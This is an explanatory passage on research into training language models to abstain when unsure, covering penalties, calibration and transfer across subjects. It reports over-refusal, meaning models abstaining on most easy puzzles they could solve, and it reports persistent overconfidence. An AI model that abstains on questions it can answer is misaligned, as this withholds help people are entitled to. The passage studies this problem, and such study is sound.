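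Models trained to abstain don't always collapse into abstaining on nearly everything. In logic puzzles with a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% and then fell to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model never recovered. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate incentives to abstain can cut errors without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

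Even a selective model abstains on some problems it could solve. The puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and abstained on 19.5%. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked again after each abstention, up to 64 attempts in total, it got 92.5% right and abstained on 0.5%. About four fifths of the new answers were correct. Asking again therefore partly remedies over-refusal, but it takes more computation and adds some wrong answers.

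### Judgement or the wording of doubt

On CRAG and MATH, accuracy among answered questions rose, which suggests that the models got better at telling when they didn't know the answer and weren't just saying "I don't know" more often. Results on obscure facts are much weaker. The 4-billion-parameter model trained by He and colleagues could answer fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified. It abstained more than a model trained with the usual reward, but was hardly more selective about which questions it answered. Averaged over ten thresholds, its accuracy when it did answer was 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for the other model.

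Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a "meta-skill" that transfers to new subjects, because their mathematics training also helped on SimpleQA. The AUROC there rose from 0.561 to 0.704. This is real evidence that the model's confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since a general reluctance to answer wouldn't change the ranking. But the model remained far too confident. It could answer only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so always abstaining would have been right on about 94% of them. With a confidence cut-off of 50%, the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining on only 54%.

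Other studies disagree about how well learned abstention transfers. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model refused more unanswerable questions on two benchmarks it was not trained on, including SelfAware. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions about time and found that abstention transferred poorly to other subjects. Supervised fine-tuning helped somewhat, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites earlier work in which abstention learned through instruction tuning generalised poorly.

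The favourable results often come from tests that count only refusals of unanswerable questions. A fairer test would pair each unanswerable question in the new subject with an answerable one in nearly the same words, like the matched clips and pictures used to train speech and image models. A model that had learned only to express doubt, and not when to do so, would refuse both questions.
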